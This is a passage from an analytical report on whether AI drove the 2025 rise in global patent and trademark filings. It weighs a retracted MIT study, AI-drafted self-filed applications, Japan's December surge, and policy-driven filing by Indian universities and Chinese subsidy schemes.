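The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has disowned *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers 2024), a paper by a doctoral student there at the time, and the paper's numbers are not evidence. It reported that scientists who used AI filed 39% more patent applications, and for a few months economists seemed to have a direct measurement of AI's effect on patenting. The paper was influential, and its design still shows what a convincing study would look like.

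Toner-Rodgers described an experiment in the research laboratory of a large, unnamed US company. By this account, the company gave 1,018 scientists in 221 teams a tool for discovering materials. The scientists entered the properties they wanted, and a neural network trained on known materials generated candidate structures. The company introduced the tool in three waves about six months apart, starting in May 2022, and chose at random which teams would get it first.

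The design was attractive because the order was random. If teams could choose when to adopt AI, the most ambitious might go first, and they would probably file more patents anyway. With random waves, a researcher can compare teams that have the tool with similar teams still waiting for it.

Toner-Rodgers reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed more patent applications and produced 17% more product prototypes. The effects on discovery and patenting supposedly appeared after five or six months, and the effect on prototypes after more than a year. Output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists and hardly at all among the bottom third. Toner-Rodgers attributed the difference to how well scientists could pick out the good candidates from the model's suggestions.

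If the researchers behind 15% of the world's patent applications had all adopted such a tool in a single year, an effect of 39% would have raised the total by about 6%, which is the whole increase that WIPO reported for 2025.

On 16 May 2025, after a confidential internal review, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in the paper, said they had brought their concerns to the university and that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. It also asked for the paper to be withdrawn from *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. MIT cited student privacy law for not disclosing the outcome of the review, and said only that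 the author was no longer at the university.

MIT's doubts extend to where the data came from, so the 39% figure can't be used even as a rough estimate, and cutting it to 20% to be cautious would have no basis. The paper is not evidence that AI increases patenting or that it has no effect.

One of the paper's footnotes cites a criticism that doesn't depend on the paper's own data. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined 2.2 million crystal structures proposed by an AI tool from Google DeepMind. Toner-Rodgers notes that they found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility and utility". A patent requires similar qualities, so a model can evidently propose millions of candidates without producing many inventions.

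### What studies of companies have found

Other studies have looked for AI's effects in data on many companies. Their results are more modest and mostly concern products, trademarks and productivity, which are only indirectly related to patent applications.

The most favourable result comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025), a study of start-ups. It measures a start-up's AI capability from job advertisements, social media articles and news reports. An increase of one standard deviation, which includes about 30 more AI job advertisements and 15 more news reports, was associated with about 0.6 more new software products and 0.4 more updated ones in the following year. For start-ups that make physical products, the increases were about 2.5 new products and two updated ones.

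A thriving start-up may hire more people, get more press and release more products with or without AI. To account for this, the study controls for various characteristics of the firms and uses instrumental variables, a technique that tries to isolate changes in AI capability unrelated to a firm's success. The effect remained positive, but the instrumental-variable estimates were so much larger than the ordinary ones that the study relies on them only for the direction of the effect. Even if the effect is real, it may not show up in WIPO's figures, because the study counts software products by their copyrights, which are not part of WIPO's patent, trademark or design totals.

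The evidence is weaker for trademarks, which are also part of WIPO's totals. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) tests whether firms with more AI capability later register more trademarks, by comparing each firm with itself over time. The estimated effect was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.09, so the true effect could easily be zero. AI capability was associated with more trademarks in firms with high "AI readiness", which is roughly how well suited a firm's field is to AI. That association was significant only at the 10% level on one measure of readiness, and at the 5% level on another. If the pattern is real, AI's effect on filings should be concentrated in some industries, and an average over all firms could miss it.

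The evidence that AI makes firms more productive is also mixed, according to a review of earlier work in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). The review cites Calvino and Fontanelli (2026), who found that firms using AI in France are more productive largely because firms that are already productive adopt it. The exception was firms that develop AI in-house. *Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026) cites early evidence of gains among firms at the frontier of AI development, but calls it "still scattered".

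That exception complicates attempts to measure AI-assisted invention. A firm that builds its own AI may patent both the AI and what it discovers with it. If such firms file more applications, some of the increase belongs to the first explanation. Firms that buy AI tools from others and patent something else, such as drugs or alloys, would provide the cleanest test. But in France, the advantage of firms using other people's AI mostly reflected how productive they already were.

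### Higher research spending

Research spending also rose in 2025, and more research leads to more filings whether or not AI makes it more productive. For example, a company whose 100 researchers file 20 applications a year might hire ten more researchers, buy everyone an AI tool and file 23 applications the next year. Its filings would have risen by 15% since it adopted AI. But 110 researchers would have filed 22 applications at the old rate, so only one of the three extra applications could be due to the tool, and even that one could be luck.

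WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) estimated that global R&D spending grew by 2.9% in 2024 and predicted that growth would slow to 2.3% in 2025. Instead, growth rose to more than 3.3% after inflation, as 闫 reports from the 2026 edition.

| Growth in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | 4.9% | 6% |
| R&D spending | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Applications per unit of R&D (calculated) | 1.9% | 2.6% |

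Applications grew faster than spending in both years, and the gap widened slightly. AI-assisted invention may explain part of the gap, but so may anything else that leads companies to file more applications for the same research, such as subsidies or cheaper drafting.

The size of the gap also depends on whose R&D spending is counted. If we use the 5.8% growth in corporate R&D, applications per unit of research grew by only 0.2% in 2025, which leaves almost nothing for AI to explain. Companies file most patents, which is a reason to prefer the corporate figure. But it covers less than half of the world's R&D spending, which WIPO expects to reach $3.4 trillion in 2026, according to 金 (2026), in *中国位居2026全球创新指数第十*, a Chinese business-news report on the index. Because research takes time to produce inventions, it may be better to compare 2025 filings with 2024 spending, which gives a gap of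 3%. These reasonable methods give such different answers that the calculation cannot detect an effect of one or two percentage points.

闫 reports that software, AI and defence-related research drove the increase in corporate spending. Much of the new money therefore went into building AI, and any patents that result are on AI itself. The increase is weaker evidence that chemists or engineers in other fields are inventing more with AI's help.

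AI can also make research look less productive than it is. If a drug company spends heavily on computing to run its models, its R&D budget grows without any new scientists. Its applications per R&D dollar could then fall even while each scientist files more.

WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) describes growth in innovation investment in 2025 as mostly below trend and technological progress as continuing "at a slower pace". That is surprising if AI set off a surge of invention that year, although WIPO's indicators of progress include things like computing power and not the number of inventions.

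### Why patent records don't show who used AI

AI-assisted invention would be much easier to measure if applications stated whether AI had helped. In the United States, inventorship rules keep most of this information out of the record.

In 2022 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a natural person can be an inventor. The law firm Fox Rothschild points out that the court did not decide how much a person must contribute when AI does part of the work.

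The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* on 28 November 2025. The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the same test to every invention. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which means having a specific solution in mind, complete enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research. A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

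The chemist who found an electrolyte with AI therefore names herself as the inventor if she meets this test, and her application looks the same as if she had found it by trial and error. The USPTO presumes that the people named are the true inventors. Examiners should reject an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. If an applicant's earlier foreign application names a person and an AI system as joint inventors, the US application must list only the person. The same standard applies to design patents.

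Applicants don't have to mention AI elsewhere either. They have a duty to give the USPTO information that bears on whether an invention deserves a patent, but Akopyan (2026) explains in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* that using AI does not by itself trigger this duty, which depends on the information the AI turned up.

Applicants also have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. On 2 April 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* that a patent is invalid if it lists the wrong inventors and the owner cannot correct the error. The case involved a human inventor who could not be reached, but IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that AI will create similar problems. A company's records may show that many people worked on an invention without showing that any of them conceived it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?*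 (2026) also warns patent owners that using AI can cause inventorship problems.

According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, the USPTO's guidance gives companies limited protection because it does not bind the courts, and judges have not yet ruled on its approach. The firm's advice appears in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). The firm expects defendants in patent lawsuits to argue that an invention had no human inventor. It adds that, after *Fortress Iron*, one claim without a human inventor might invalidate the whole patent, including the claims that people conceived.

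Nixon Peabody advises companies to ask their inventors whether they used AI and to keep the prompts. A prompt that supplies genetic data from particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet set conditions would help show that a person directed the work. If the prompt simply asked for every possible cancer treatment, people would need to have done creative work in selecting or testing the results.

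*Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026), a small pilot study, asked respondents about six cases. Some were based on prompts to ChatGPT, including one to improve an Apple patent on touchscreen gestures. Respondents generally thought that prompting was not enough to make someone an inventor, but they were more willing to recognise a person who had chosen the inputs for an AI simulation. Because this was a pilot, the results indicate at most which uses of AI are legally safer.

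These rules could reduce filings as well as hide AI's role in them. When no person clearly conceived an invention, Nixon Peabody suggests considering whether to keep it as a trade secret. A laboratory could then make more discoveries with AI but apply to patent a smaller share of them than before. If companies follow the advice to record their use of AI, the best evidence will be in private files that outsiders will see mainly when a patent is litigated.

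### Which AI tools could have affected the 2025 figures?

Any increase in 2025 filings from AI-assisted invention came from tools that researchers already had by then. A chemist who used AI to find a promising electrolyte in the spring of 2024 might have needed until early 2025 to test it and file a domestic patent application. Applications abroad come later still, so many of those filed in 2025 were for inventions made in 2023 or 2024, with the AI of that time. The AI agents that PYMNTS described in June 2026 can affect only filing counts after 2025.

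The recent legal changes also came too late. The USPTO issued its new guidance less than five weeks before the end of 2025, and the court decided *Fortress Iron* the following April. For most of 2025, the office applied its February 2024 guidance, under which it judged a person's contribution by criteria that courts had developed for joint inventors. If the new, simpler rule encourages companies to patent what they invent with AI, the effect will first appear in the 2026 filings.

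AI can also increase the number of filings without increasing their growth rate. Suppose that researchers who use AI account for 20% of the world's applications and file 10% more than they would without it. The total is then about 2% higher. If AI raised the total by the same percentage in 2024 and 2025, it did not affect the growth rate between those years.

For AI-assisted invention to produce the whole 6% increase, its effect on the total would have had to rise from 2% to about 8% in one year. With the same 10% boost, the share of applications from researchers using AI would have had to jump from 20% to about 80%. Such fast adoption is very implausible, especially because laboratories need time to turn a new tool into results. A rise from 20% to 30% is much more plausible and would have added about one percentage point of growth. Without it, WIPO's total would still have rounded to 3.9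 million.

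## Third explanation: applications made cheaper by AI

AI could also raise the number of filings without anyone inventing more. Many ideas are never filed because applying costs more than they seem worth, and people would file some of them if applications were cheaper. This could happen much faster than an effect on invention, since someone who already has an idea can use a chatbot to file within a week.

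### What preparing an application involves

Before filing, the chemist with the new battery electrolyte or her attorney searches earlier patents and scientific papers for prior art. The attorney interviews her and writes the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent will cover. The claims need to cover more than her exact recipe, or a competitor could change one ingredient and avoid the patent, but if they cover a whole family of solvents, the examiner may find an earlier example. The description has to be detailed enough for other chemists to make everything she claims, and some inventions also need drawings. Later the examiner usually raises objections, and the attorney replies with arguments or narrower claims. The chemist can't add missing technical details then without losing her original filing date.

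Language models can help with most of this. They can summarise prior art, turn notes into claims, expand an outline into a long description and draft a reply to the examiner. Mark Summerfield, an Australian patent specialist, writes in Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025) that even a general-purpose chatbot can speed up good work by an experienced drafter. He argues that without such a drafter, the chatbot tends to claim the list of parts it was given and often fails to explain how to build something truly new. Models have improved since December 2025, but his assessment applies to the tools people had when they wrote the applications in WIPO's latest count.

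Trademark and design applications contain much less writing than patent applications. A trademark applicant needs a sign and a list of goods and services, and should preferably search for similar marks. AI can suggest names, run the search and pick the classes of goods and services. A design application consists mostly of pictures, which image generators can help produce. When people apply for either right on their own, the official fee is a large part of the cost, and AI doesn't reduce it.

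### When does a lower cost lead to another filing?

In the simplest model, an applicant files when the expected value of the right exceeds the cost of applying for it. The expected value is the value of the right multiplied by the chance of getting it.

Suppose inventors have 1,000 ideas, with expected values spread evenly from $0 to $50,000, and an application costs $10,000. They file applications for the 800 ideas worth more than that. If AI cuts the cost to $6,000, another 80 ideas become worth filing, and the total rises by 10% to 880. The 80 added applications are worth $8,000 on average, compared with $30,000 for the original 800. The added applications make up 9% of all filings but less than 3% of their total value.

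Most of the benefit goes to people who would have applied anyway. They save $3.2 million in total, while the owners of the 80 added ideas gain $160,000 after costs. AI could therefore save patent applicants a lot of money without adding many applications.

The 10% figure assumes that values are spread evenly, but most real patents are worth little and a few are worth a fortune. If the 1,000 ideas instead had an average value of $5,000 and followed an exponential distribution, in which higher values become steadily rarer, the same cost cut would raise filings from about 135 to 301. The increase depends on how many ideas were just below the old threshold, which is unknown because nobody has a list of the ideas that people decided not to patent.

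Companies may also work to a budget instead of judging each idea separately. A patent department with $1 million can pay for 100 applications at $10,000 each, or 166 at $6,000. If it has enough ideas and spends the whole budget, its filings rise by about two-thirds.

Applicants can also misjudge what an application is worth. Someone who mistakes a fluent draft for a strong one will overestimate the chance of a patent, and may file an application worth less than the official fee alone. AI would then add filings that lose applicants money.

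Under the model, cheaper drafting should increase filings most where filing fees are low and applicants can postpone the other costs, so those filings are the first place to look for an effect. The increase should be smaller for filings abroad, which still require foreign fees and often translations and local attorneys.

### People who file without an attorney

Conditions in Australia are nearly ideal for such an effect. A provisional application there costs A$100 and holds the applicant's priority date for 12 months while they decide whether to file a full one. IP Australia, the national office, does not examine it. The office's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026) reports that provisional filings rose by 58.1% in 2025, from 4,343 to 6,867. The share of provisional applicants without an attorney rose from 27% to 52%. About 63% had never filed for a patent before, compared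 with around 42% in the previous four years.

In Patentology, Summerfield counted 2,563 provisional applications filed by people who represented themselves in the first ten months of 2025, up from 993 in the same months of 2024. Attorney filings barely changed, falling from 2,456 to 2,416. Self-filed applications had not outnumbered those from attorneys in any of the previous 30 years. If Australians had simply become more inventive, attorneys should have filed more applications too.

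Some of these applicants file in bulk. Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (Summerfield, 2026) reports that one company, formed on 12 December 2025, filed 158 provisional applications before the end of that month, all naming the same human inventor. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without automated help.

This evidence is still circumstantial. IP Australia infers the role of AI from who is filing, and says only that the pattern is consistent with cheaper drafting and searching. Applicants don't have to declare that a chatbot wrote the text, and the public can't read abandoned provisional applications. But the timing, the newcomers and the flat attorney filings all suggest that AI is the cause, and Summerfield can think of no other plausible one.

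The pattern in South Africa is similar. Inventors there used to file 40 to 50 provisional applications a month without an attorney, but they filed 153 in September 2025 and 205 in January 2026, according to *The Rise Of The DIY Patent* (Davies, 2026), an article from the law firm Adams & Adams. Davies suspects AI is involved, partly because of the applications' titles, such as "AI-Powered Holistic Bereavement Support and Insurance Claims Integration Platform".

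None of this explains WIPO's record, because WIPO leaves provisional applications out of its total. Standard patent applications in Australia fell by 0.5% in 2025, according to Chapter 2 of IP Australia's annual report. Those filed without an attorney rose in the first ten months of the year, but only from 373 to 559.

### Full applications in Europe

The United Kingdom is more relevant to the world total. The UK Intellectual Property Office received 25,144 patent applications in the year to March 2026, about 6,000 more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The office says it is monitoring "the increased number of AI-assisted filings made by unrepresented applicants", but gives no figure for them. Most of the growth came from within the country, according to the office's *Innovation and Growth* (2026).

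UK applicants pay separately for the office to search the prior art. Search requests rose by only 1,146, about one for every five extra applications. Some people who filed late in the year will have requested a search since then, but the gap is what one would expect if many of the new applicants were trying a cheap first step and had not committed to the rest of the process.

A fee increase complicates the British figures. In November 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *Are you prepared for the UK IPO's upcoming fee increase?* that fees would rise by an average of 25% on 1 April 2026. Owners renewed existing rights early to avoid it, which brought forward about £7 million of the UK IPO's income. Trademark applications rose by 19.6% and design applications by 7.1% in the same year, both to record levels. Some applicants presumably filed early too, which could have contributed to these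 increases.

There is some evidence that AI is influencing trademark filings in the United States. Applicants there can file for a name they intend to use but haven't used yet. The share of these intent-to-use applications has grown over two years, according to Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase*. Attorneys link the trend to AI tools and to lawyers who file many applications at once to see which succeed. That is professional opinion, and a higher share of one type of application doesn't show that AI has raised the total.

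Elsewhere in Europe, *National offices report increases in national patent applications throughout Europe* (2026), an article by the patent law firm EIP, found growth at all seven national offices it reviewed. In Sweden, the number of applicants without representation doubled. The Norwegian Industrial Property Office noticed many applications that appeared to be AI-drafted, and its director mentions the growing use of AI in drafting in the office's *Årsrapport 2025*. EIP estimates that a chatbot can reduce the upfront cost from several thousand euros to a few hundred, a much larger cut than in the model above.

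However, Danish and Finnish inventors can use the same chatbots, and filings in Denmark and Finland fell, according to the Danish Patent and Trademark Office's *Årsstatistik 2025* (2026) and the Finnish Patent and Registration Office's *Statistik över inhemska patentansökningar 2025* (2026). Filings at the European Patent Office (EPO), where a patent costs far more than at a single national office, grew only slightly, according to the EPO's *Demand for European patents in 2025 exceeded 200 000 for first time*.

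| Office | Change in patent applications |
|---|---|
| Norway | almost +40% |
| United Kingdom (year to March 2026) | +31.0% |
| Sweden | +13% |
| Austria | about +4% |
| European Patent Office | +1.4% |
| Denmark | −3.4% |
| Finland | −9.0% |

The cost model fits the small rise at the EPO, but it does not explain the differences between the Nordic countries, so local causes must matter too. EIP mentions a European fund that subsidises small companies' applications, more filing by universities, and a 2023 Italian reform that gave universities ownership of their researchers' inventions.

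The numbers are also small. Sweden received 2,425 applications in 2014 and Norway 1,627, and filings at most of the offices EIP reviewed gradually fell in the following years, so even Norway's 40% means several hundred applications. The entire British increase equals less than 3% of the 220,000 applications added worldwide. In the United States, new filings rose by only 2%, to about 475,000, in the year to September 2025, according to testimony from the USPTO's director, Squires (2026). Summerfield suspects that the USPTO is receiving tens of thousands of weak AI-drafted applications, but this is a guess, because the office keeps unpublished applications secret.

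### Japan's extraordinary December

One month in Japan added more applications to the world total than all of these newcomers did. The Japan Patent Office (JPO) received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 51,600 (168.9%) more than in December 2024, according to JPO's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). Applications for the whole year rose by 51,458, so filings in the first eleven months did not grow.

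WIPO's figure for Japan, a rise of about 47,000, counts applications by origin, so it may not match the office's figure. But December probably accounts for nearly all of the rise. The extra applications equal almost a quarter of the world increase. Without them, world filings would have grown by about 4.6% in 2025, compared with 4.9% the year before. The apparent acceleration that coincided with Daren Tang's remark about AI may therefore be due to one month's filings at one office.

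These were new applications, not old inventions arriving from abroad. National phase entries in Japan that month rose only 4.7% from a year earlier, to 6,626. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the December figure an "unusual surge" but does not explain it.

SoftBank is an obvious candidate for this explanation. In its *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026), the Tokyo law firm Sonoda & Kobayashi counted 252 published SoftBank applications in 2023, 10,600 in 2025 and another 18,315 in 2026 by August. Toyota, the largest applicant in Japan in 2024, had 5,825. SoftBank's filing campaign is thus much bigger than the 2,985 generative AI patent families in WIPO's study suggest. About 88% of its published applications since the start of 2025 are in a class for business and administrative software, where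 an applicant can describe many variations without building a prototype.

SoftBank also ran a contest from August to October 2025 that invited students to submit ideas using generative AI, with a grand prize of 10 million yen. Under the rules, SoftBank acquired the rights to the entries and could turn them into patent applications. December would be a natural time to file them.

But no public record yet connects SoftBank to the December surge, and Sonoda & Kobayashi say only that SoftBank's earlier growth may be linked to its investments in AI. Even if SoftBank filed most of the 51,600 applications, they could support any of the three AI explanations, although it is hard to imagine a company preparing tens of thousands of applications in a few months at ordinary attorneys' rates.

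The JPO should publish most of the December applications around June 2027, and the applicants' names will show whether one company was responsible. If thousands of applications share the same structure and differ only in a few nouns, that will be strong evidence of automated drafting. If many different companies filed them, a deadline or rule change would be a better explanation, in which case filings should have dipped soon afterwards.

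### What happened to scientific papers

Researchers have measured the effect of easier writing more carefully in science. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi and colleagues examined more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The preprints came from three large archives and dated from January 2018 to June 2024.

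To detect AI use, the researchers compared the words in each abstract with those typical of human writing and of language models. They assumed that an author adopted AI with their first flagged paper, then compared the author's later output with that of similar scientists who had not adopted it. Adopters posted about a third more papers in the archive for physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more in the archives for biology and social science. The increase was larger, 43% to 89%, for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably take longer to write in English.

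The study also found that polished prose was no longer a reliable sign of quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of journal publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Patent examiners could face the same difficulty, since they used to be able to recognize a hopeless application from its first page.

The size of the effect is less certain than those percentages suggest. Scientists may adopt AI just when they have several papers to finish, which would make its effect look larger than it is. Abstracts also show only some uses of AI, and scientists who heavily edit AI-written text may be counted as non-users. The data end in mid-2024, so they don't cover newer models.

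Posting a preprint is free, and scientists usually do their own writing. A company pays fees for every patent application, and its attorney files what the company orders, so faster drafting may only lower the company's bill or raise the law firm's profit. In Australia, provisional filings by attorneys fell slightly in 2025, although attorneys had access to the same tools. The study also followed existing authors, whereas the Australian growth came mostly from people who had never filed before. The analogy shows that easier writing can raise output substantially, but it does not establish that patent applications would rise by 30% or 50%.

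Researchers could adapt the method to patents by comparing published descriptions from before and after ChatGPT's release, separately for applicants with and without attorneys. The comparison would need care because patent language was formulaic long before AI. But it would measure AI use in the text itself, which the offices' counts of newcomers cannot do.

### Wider access or a flood of weak applications?

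Inventors who can't afford an attorney used to have few good options. Davies sees the South African surge as a hopeful sign that ordinary people are entering a system that had mainly served those who could pay. Their applications cover taxi dispatch, mobile payments, water filters and insurance for lobola, a customary marriage payment. A provisional application lets them show an idea to investors while keeping the priority date.

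A provisional application protects only what its text describes. Suppose the inventor of a water filter files an AI-written provisional application, demonstrates the filter at a trade fair, and hires an attorney ten months later. The attorney finds that the application never explains how the membrane works. A new application can include the explanation, but that part gets the later filing date, and the inventor's own demonstration may count against it. In South Africa, a registered patent attorney must sign the complete specification, so the inventor will need an attorney in any case.

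Summerfield also warns that describing an invention to a free chatbot before filing could count as disclosure and destroy the invention's novelty, because the chatbot's terms may allow its provider to train on what users type. If the AI also contributed the idea itself, the idea may not be patentable under the inventorship rules.

In 2017, Summerfield found that more than 90% of self-filed provisional applications in Australia had led to no further action, and nearly 80% of self-filed standard applications had produced nothing of value. Patentology predicts that AI will not change these results much, and calls the new applications "slopplications". Part of that verdict seems too harsh. Provisional applications are meant to let people test an idea cheaply, so someone who spends A$100, finds no buyers and gives up has used the system properly. The 2017 results also predate chatbots, which can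 fix problems that were common in self-drafted applications.

Abandonment also limits the office's workload. If one in ten of the 2,563 self-filed provisional applications leads to a standard application, Australia will receive about 256 more standard applications, less than 1% of its yearly total. Even if half do, the increase will be around 4%. Those applications could still take up more than their share of the office's time. Offices told EIP that AI-drafted applications are often unclear and have formal defects. An inventor who used a chatbot to write the draft may also use it to answer an examiner's objections, without understanding the objections or the answers.

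A large increase in filings is more likely to come from large companies than from amateurs. Large companies can pay for examination, and cheap drafting would let them surround one product with dozens of narrow applications, which competitors would have to read and design around. SoftBank's 18,315 applications published in 2026 equal about 8% of the examination requests that the JPO received in 2025. If SoftBank requests examination for most of them, Japan will have more work from one company than Australia has from all its amateurs. Applicants in Japan have three years to make that request, and total requests fell by 0.8% in 2025, so the new filings have added little to the examiners' work so far.

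### Rules, backlogs and AI in the patent office

Offices have mostly applied their existing rules to AI-written text. In April 2024, the USPTO issued guidance saying that a person must sign any document drafted with AI, and that signing certifies they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. This discourages careless filing by attorneys, who can lose their licence, but is less of a deterrent to first-time inventors who believe the chatbot.

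Many offices report delays, but the most delayed British applications were filed before the release of ChatGPT. The number that had waited more than 42 months for a first examination report rose from 2,332 to 4,323 in the year to March 2026. To be that late, an application had to date from September 2022 or earlier, so AI can only have delayed these cases indirectly, through newer filings that took up examiners' time. *New UKIPO figures reveal extent of patent examination backlog* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reports that the office blamed both the increase in applications and trouble with its new digital service.

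The American backlog shrank while AI drafting spread. According to the USPTO (2026), it fell from a peak of almost 838,000 unexamined applications in January 2025 to about 777,000 by April 2026. *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*, a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, warns that the effort to reduce the backlog puts examiner retention and the quality of examination at risk. Applicants have not yet seen shorter waits. Squires put the average wait for a first decision at 22.2 months in February 2026, up from 20.5 months in January 2025.

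Offices also use AI to save time, but they leave the decisions to people. The Norwegian Industrial Property Office (2026) says that AI supports its case handling and an examiner always makes the final decision. At the USPTO, AI helps with classification, other work before examination, and prior-art searches, according to OBWB's *AI Use at the USPTO*. The AI does not judge whether an invention is obvious or adequately described, the grounds on which a fluent application without substance should fail.

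A USPTO pilot called ASAP! runs an automated search and sends the applicant a list of possible prior art before an examiner starts work, according to the National Law Review. The applicant can then amend the claims, delay examination, or abandon the application and get some of the fees back. If applicants abandon weak applications at this stage, examiners will have fewer to read. The filing statistics will not change, because the office has already counted those applications.

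## Fourth explanation: government policy and the economy

World filing totals rose and fell with government policy and the economy long before chatbots could write patent claims. In 2014 the number of designs fell by 8.1%, the first decline in 20 years, because residents of China filed far fewer, according to Managing IP's *Patent and trade mark filings rise, but design applications fall*. In 2019 patent applications fell by 3%, again because of China. Outside China they rose by 2.3%, according to IIPLA's *World Intellectual Property Indicators report*.

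A sceptic can attribute much of the change in filings in 2025 to policy and the business cycle, with AI adding little. China probably added between 110,000 and 160,000 patent applications, an increase of 6% to 9%. WIPO's figures imply that growth at China's patent office had averaged about 7% a year over the previous decade, so 2025 looks ordinary. In India, universities seeking a better place in the national rankings filed more than half of the additional applications. Nearly all of Japan's increase came in a single month, which would be odd if the cause were AI, since people use it all year. American filings fell. Trademark filings recovered along with business activity, and design filings declined.

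### India's universities

The evidence for a policy effect is best in India. In September 2021 the government cut patent fees for educational institutions by 80%. They now pay 1,600 rupees (less than $20) to file an application electronically, while a company pays 8,000. IPWatchdog's *India Amends Patent Rules and Reduces Fees by 80% for Educational Institutions* (2021) explains that high fees had kept universities from filing and that the cut was meant to encourage them. The discount covers private as well as public institutions and applies to fees from filing to renewal, according to ThePrint's *Private universities filed 32x more patents than govt universities* (2026). Universities can also ask for faster examination.

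They responded on a huge scale. BananaIP, an Indian law firm, compiled these figures from the patent office's public dashboard. The growth rates and the 2020 total are calculated from those figures.

| Applicants at the Indian office | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and other organisations | 42,606 | 47,687 | 51,989 | 4% | 9% |
| Educational institutions | 915 | 33,680 | 50,525 | 40% | 50% |
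| Individuals | 11,239 | 19,386 | 24,644 | 14% | 27% |
| Small businesses | 927 | 2,085 | 3,869 | 35% | 86% |
| Start-ups | 1,825 | 2,319 | 3,323 | 22% | 43% |
| Total | 57,512 | 105,157 | 134,350 | 16% | 28% |

The totals include applications from abroad, so they are higher than WIPO's count of applications by Indian residents. Educational institutions filed 16,845 more applications in 2025 than in 2024. That is 58% of the increase at the Indian office and almost 8% of the increase worldwide. If these institutions had filed the same number as in 2024, world filings would have grown by about 5.5% instead of 6%.

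Cheap filing makes it possible for universities to apply for many patents, and the National Institutional Ranking Framework (NIRF), the government's official university ranking, gives them a reason to do so. It awards up to ten marks for granted patents and up to five for published applications over three years, according to AcademicJobs' *Patent Filings Surge at Private Indian Universities, But Approvals Lag Behind IITs*. The Indian office publishes applications automatically after 18 months, so a university can earn marks for an application that no examiner has read, and keep them if the examiner later refuses it.

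The economist Sunil Mani considers the ranking the main driver of the boom. His *India's IP Surge* (The India Forum, 2026) compares two imaginary universities that each obtain 20 patents, one from 1,000 applications and the other from 50. If each application and each grant earned one point, the first would score 1,020 and the second 70. The real formula gives grants more weight, and Mani concedes that filings may seem to count for only a modest part of the ranking. But a university loses nothing when an application fails, so it still has an incentive to file more. A post on the community site of Nasscom, India's software industry association, similarly calls filing more applications one of the fastest ways to climb the ranking.

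Analysts have mostly attributed the 2025 jump to the same incentives. BananaIP thinks the growth in university filings probably reflects government incentives, an official push to commercialise academic research, and patent targets that institutions set for themselves. Filings rose by 30.2% to 143,729 in the financial year to March 2026, and Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, credited the government's support for intellectual property, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Patent Filings FY26*. A minister has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the critics also think policy raised the number of filings, though they dispute the value of the applications.

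### How many of the university applications succeed?

Very few of these applications have led to patents so far. ThePrint, citing figures given to India's Parliament, reports that the 50 private institutions that filed the most submitted 19,540 applications and received 399 patents in the year to March 2025. The top 50 government institutions submitted 615 applications and received 193 patents. Grants equalled 2% of applications for the private group and 31% for the government group.

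Those percentages exaggerate the difference. Suppose a university files 100 applications in one year and 200 two years later, and the patent office takes two years to decide and grants 30% of them. In the later year the university receives 30 patents and files 200 applications, so its grant rate appears to be 15%, half the real rate. Applications from all Indian educational institutions roughly doubled in the two years to March 2025, from 19,191 to 37,679. The office was also short of examiners, and its grants to all applicants fell by 67% that year, to 33,504. The Probe's *Patent Filings in India Surge* points out that a low grant rate does not prove wrongdoing.

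Still, delay is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 2% versus 31%. Careers360's *Galgotias University* lists 4,830 applications and 36 patents for the Saveetha Institute of Medical and Technical Sciences, and 3,264 applications and 30 patents for Jain University. Galgotias University, near Delhi, had filed 2,297 applications since 2011 and received 24 patents, yet it placed between 11th and 50th in the national ranking for innovation.

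In February 2026, Galgotias had to leave an AI summit after presenting a Chinese-made robotic dog as its own work. A member of Parliament then asked whether institutions were filing applications without real inventions to obtain government incentives. The responsible minister neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that examiners test every application before granting a patent. Examination protects the public from bad patents but does not change the number of applications filed.

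### China after the subsidies

China's policies have influenced the world total more than India's, but they are less consistent with the 2025 figures. For years, local governments in China paid people to apply for patents, and officials had numerical targets to meet. If a city pays 3,000 yuan for an application that costs 2,000 to prepare, the applicant profits even if the invention is worthless. Such payments may have contributed to much of the growth in Chinese filings before 2020.

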